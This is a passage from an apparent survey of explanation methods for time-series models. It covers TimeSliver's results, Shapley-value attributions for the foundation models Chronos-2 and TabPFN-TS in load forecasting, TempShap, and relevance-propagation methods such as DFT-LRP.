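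TimeSliver's advantage nearly disappears on real data. When the experimenters retrained classifiers on only the highest-ranked time steps of sleep recordings, the area under the accuracy curve was 83.99 for TimeSliver and 83.19 for Integrated Gradients. Most of the competing methods explained a convolutional network, while TimeSliver explained its own predictions, so these comparisons also reflect differences between the models. Using TimeSliver as the classifier seems to sacrifice little accuracy. It averaged 75.6% over 26 classification datasets, against 74.3% for the best of the other methods.

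### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, computed Shapley values for two of them, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. Both accept histories of different lengths and different sets of covariates, so the researchers could hide inputs without retraining the models. They hid the oldest readings by shortening the history. They hid recent readings by marking them as missing for Chronos-2 and by deleting their rows for TabPFN-TS.

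They divided the past load into four periods and added three covariates, which makes 128 combinations. One explanation took 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS. For Chronos-2, the past load accounted for 89% of the total absolute Shapley values, holidays for 4.5%, temperature for 3.6% and sunlight for 2.7%. The covariates mattered more for accuracy than these shares suggest, since adding them reduced the average error by 27%. The scores measure how far an input moves the forecast from a long-run average, and past load sets the daily and weekly pattern.

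The four periods are coarse. The most recent is a whole day, so the scores don't show which hour of it mattered. Each additional group doubles the number of runs. Splitting the last day into 24 hours would give 30 groups and about a billion combinations, which would take Chronos-2 more than a year per forecast at the same speed. Hertel and colleagues suggest estimating the values from a sample of combinations instead. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) estimates Shapley values for single cells. Its scores measure how much each cell affects the forecast's error, so they can be computed only once the actual outcome is known. Zhao and colleagues found that removing cells one at a time underestimates the importance of cells whose information is also available elsewhere in the input.

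Wang and colleagues also applied their AttnLRP-style scores to Chronos-2. On three simulated linear datasets, the pretrained model forecast fairly well, but its scores recovered the causes less accurately than those of a transformer trained on the data. Fine-tuning helped, and so did adding a random vector to mark each variable, even without fine-tuning. The second result suggests that the model had trouble telling the variables apart. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) studies what Chronos represents internally, using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into simpler features.

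No published work appears to have tested DFT-LRP, which attributes relevance to frequencies, on a transformer. In principle, it is straightforward to apply when the first layer is linear. The formula of Vielhaben and colleagues only requires each time step's relevance to be the reading multiplied by some factor, and the ε-rule provides this. Chronos models that round readings to levels would need another approach. Multichannel models may also need more than current software offers, since *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* lists DFT-LRP as a method for single-channel series.

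In the closest existing work, Kechris and colleagues explained a foundation model's forecasts by analyzing trend and season. Both components are easier to interpret than a reading from the middle of a patch, and the trend's score does not depend on where the patches begin.
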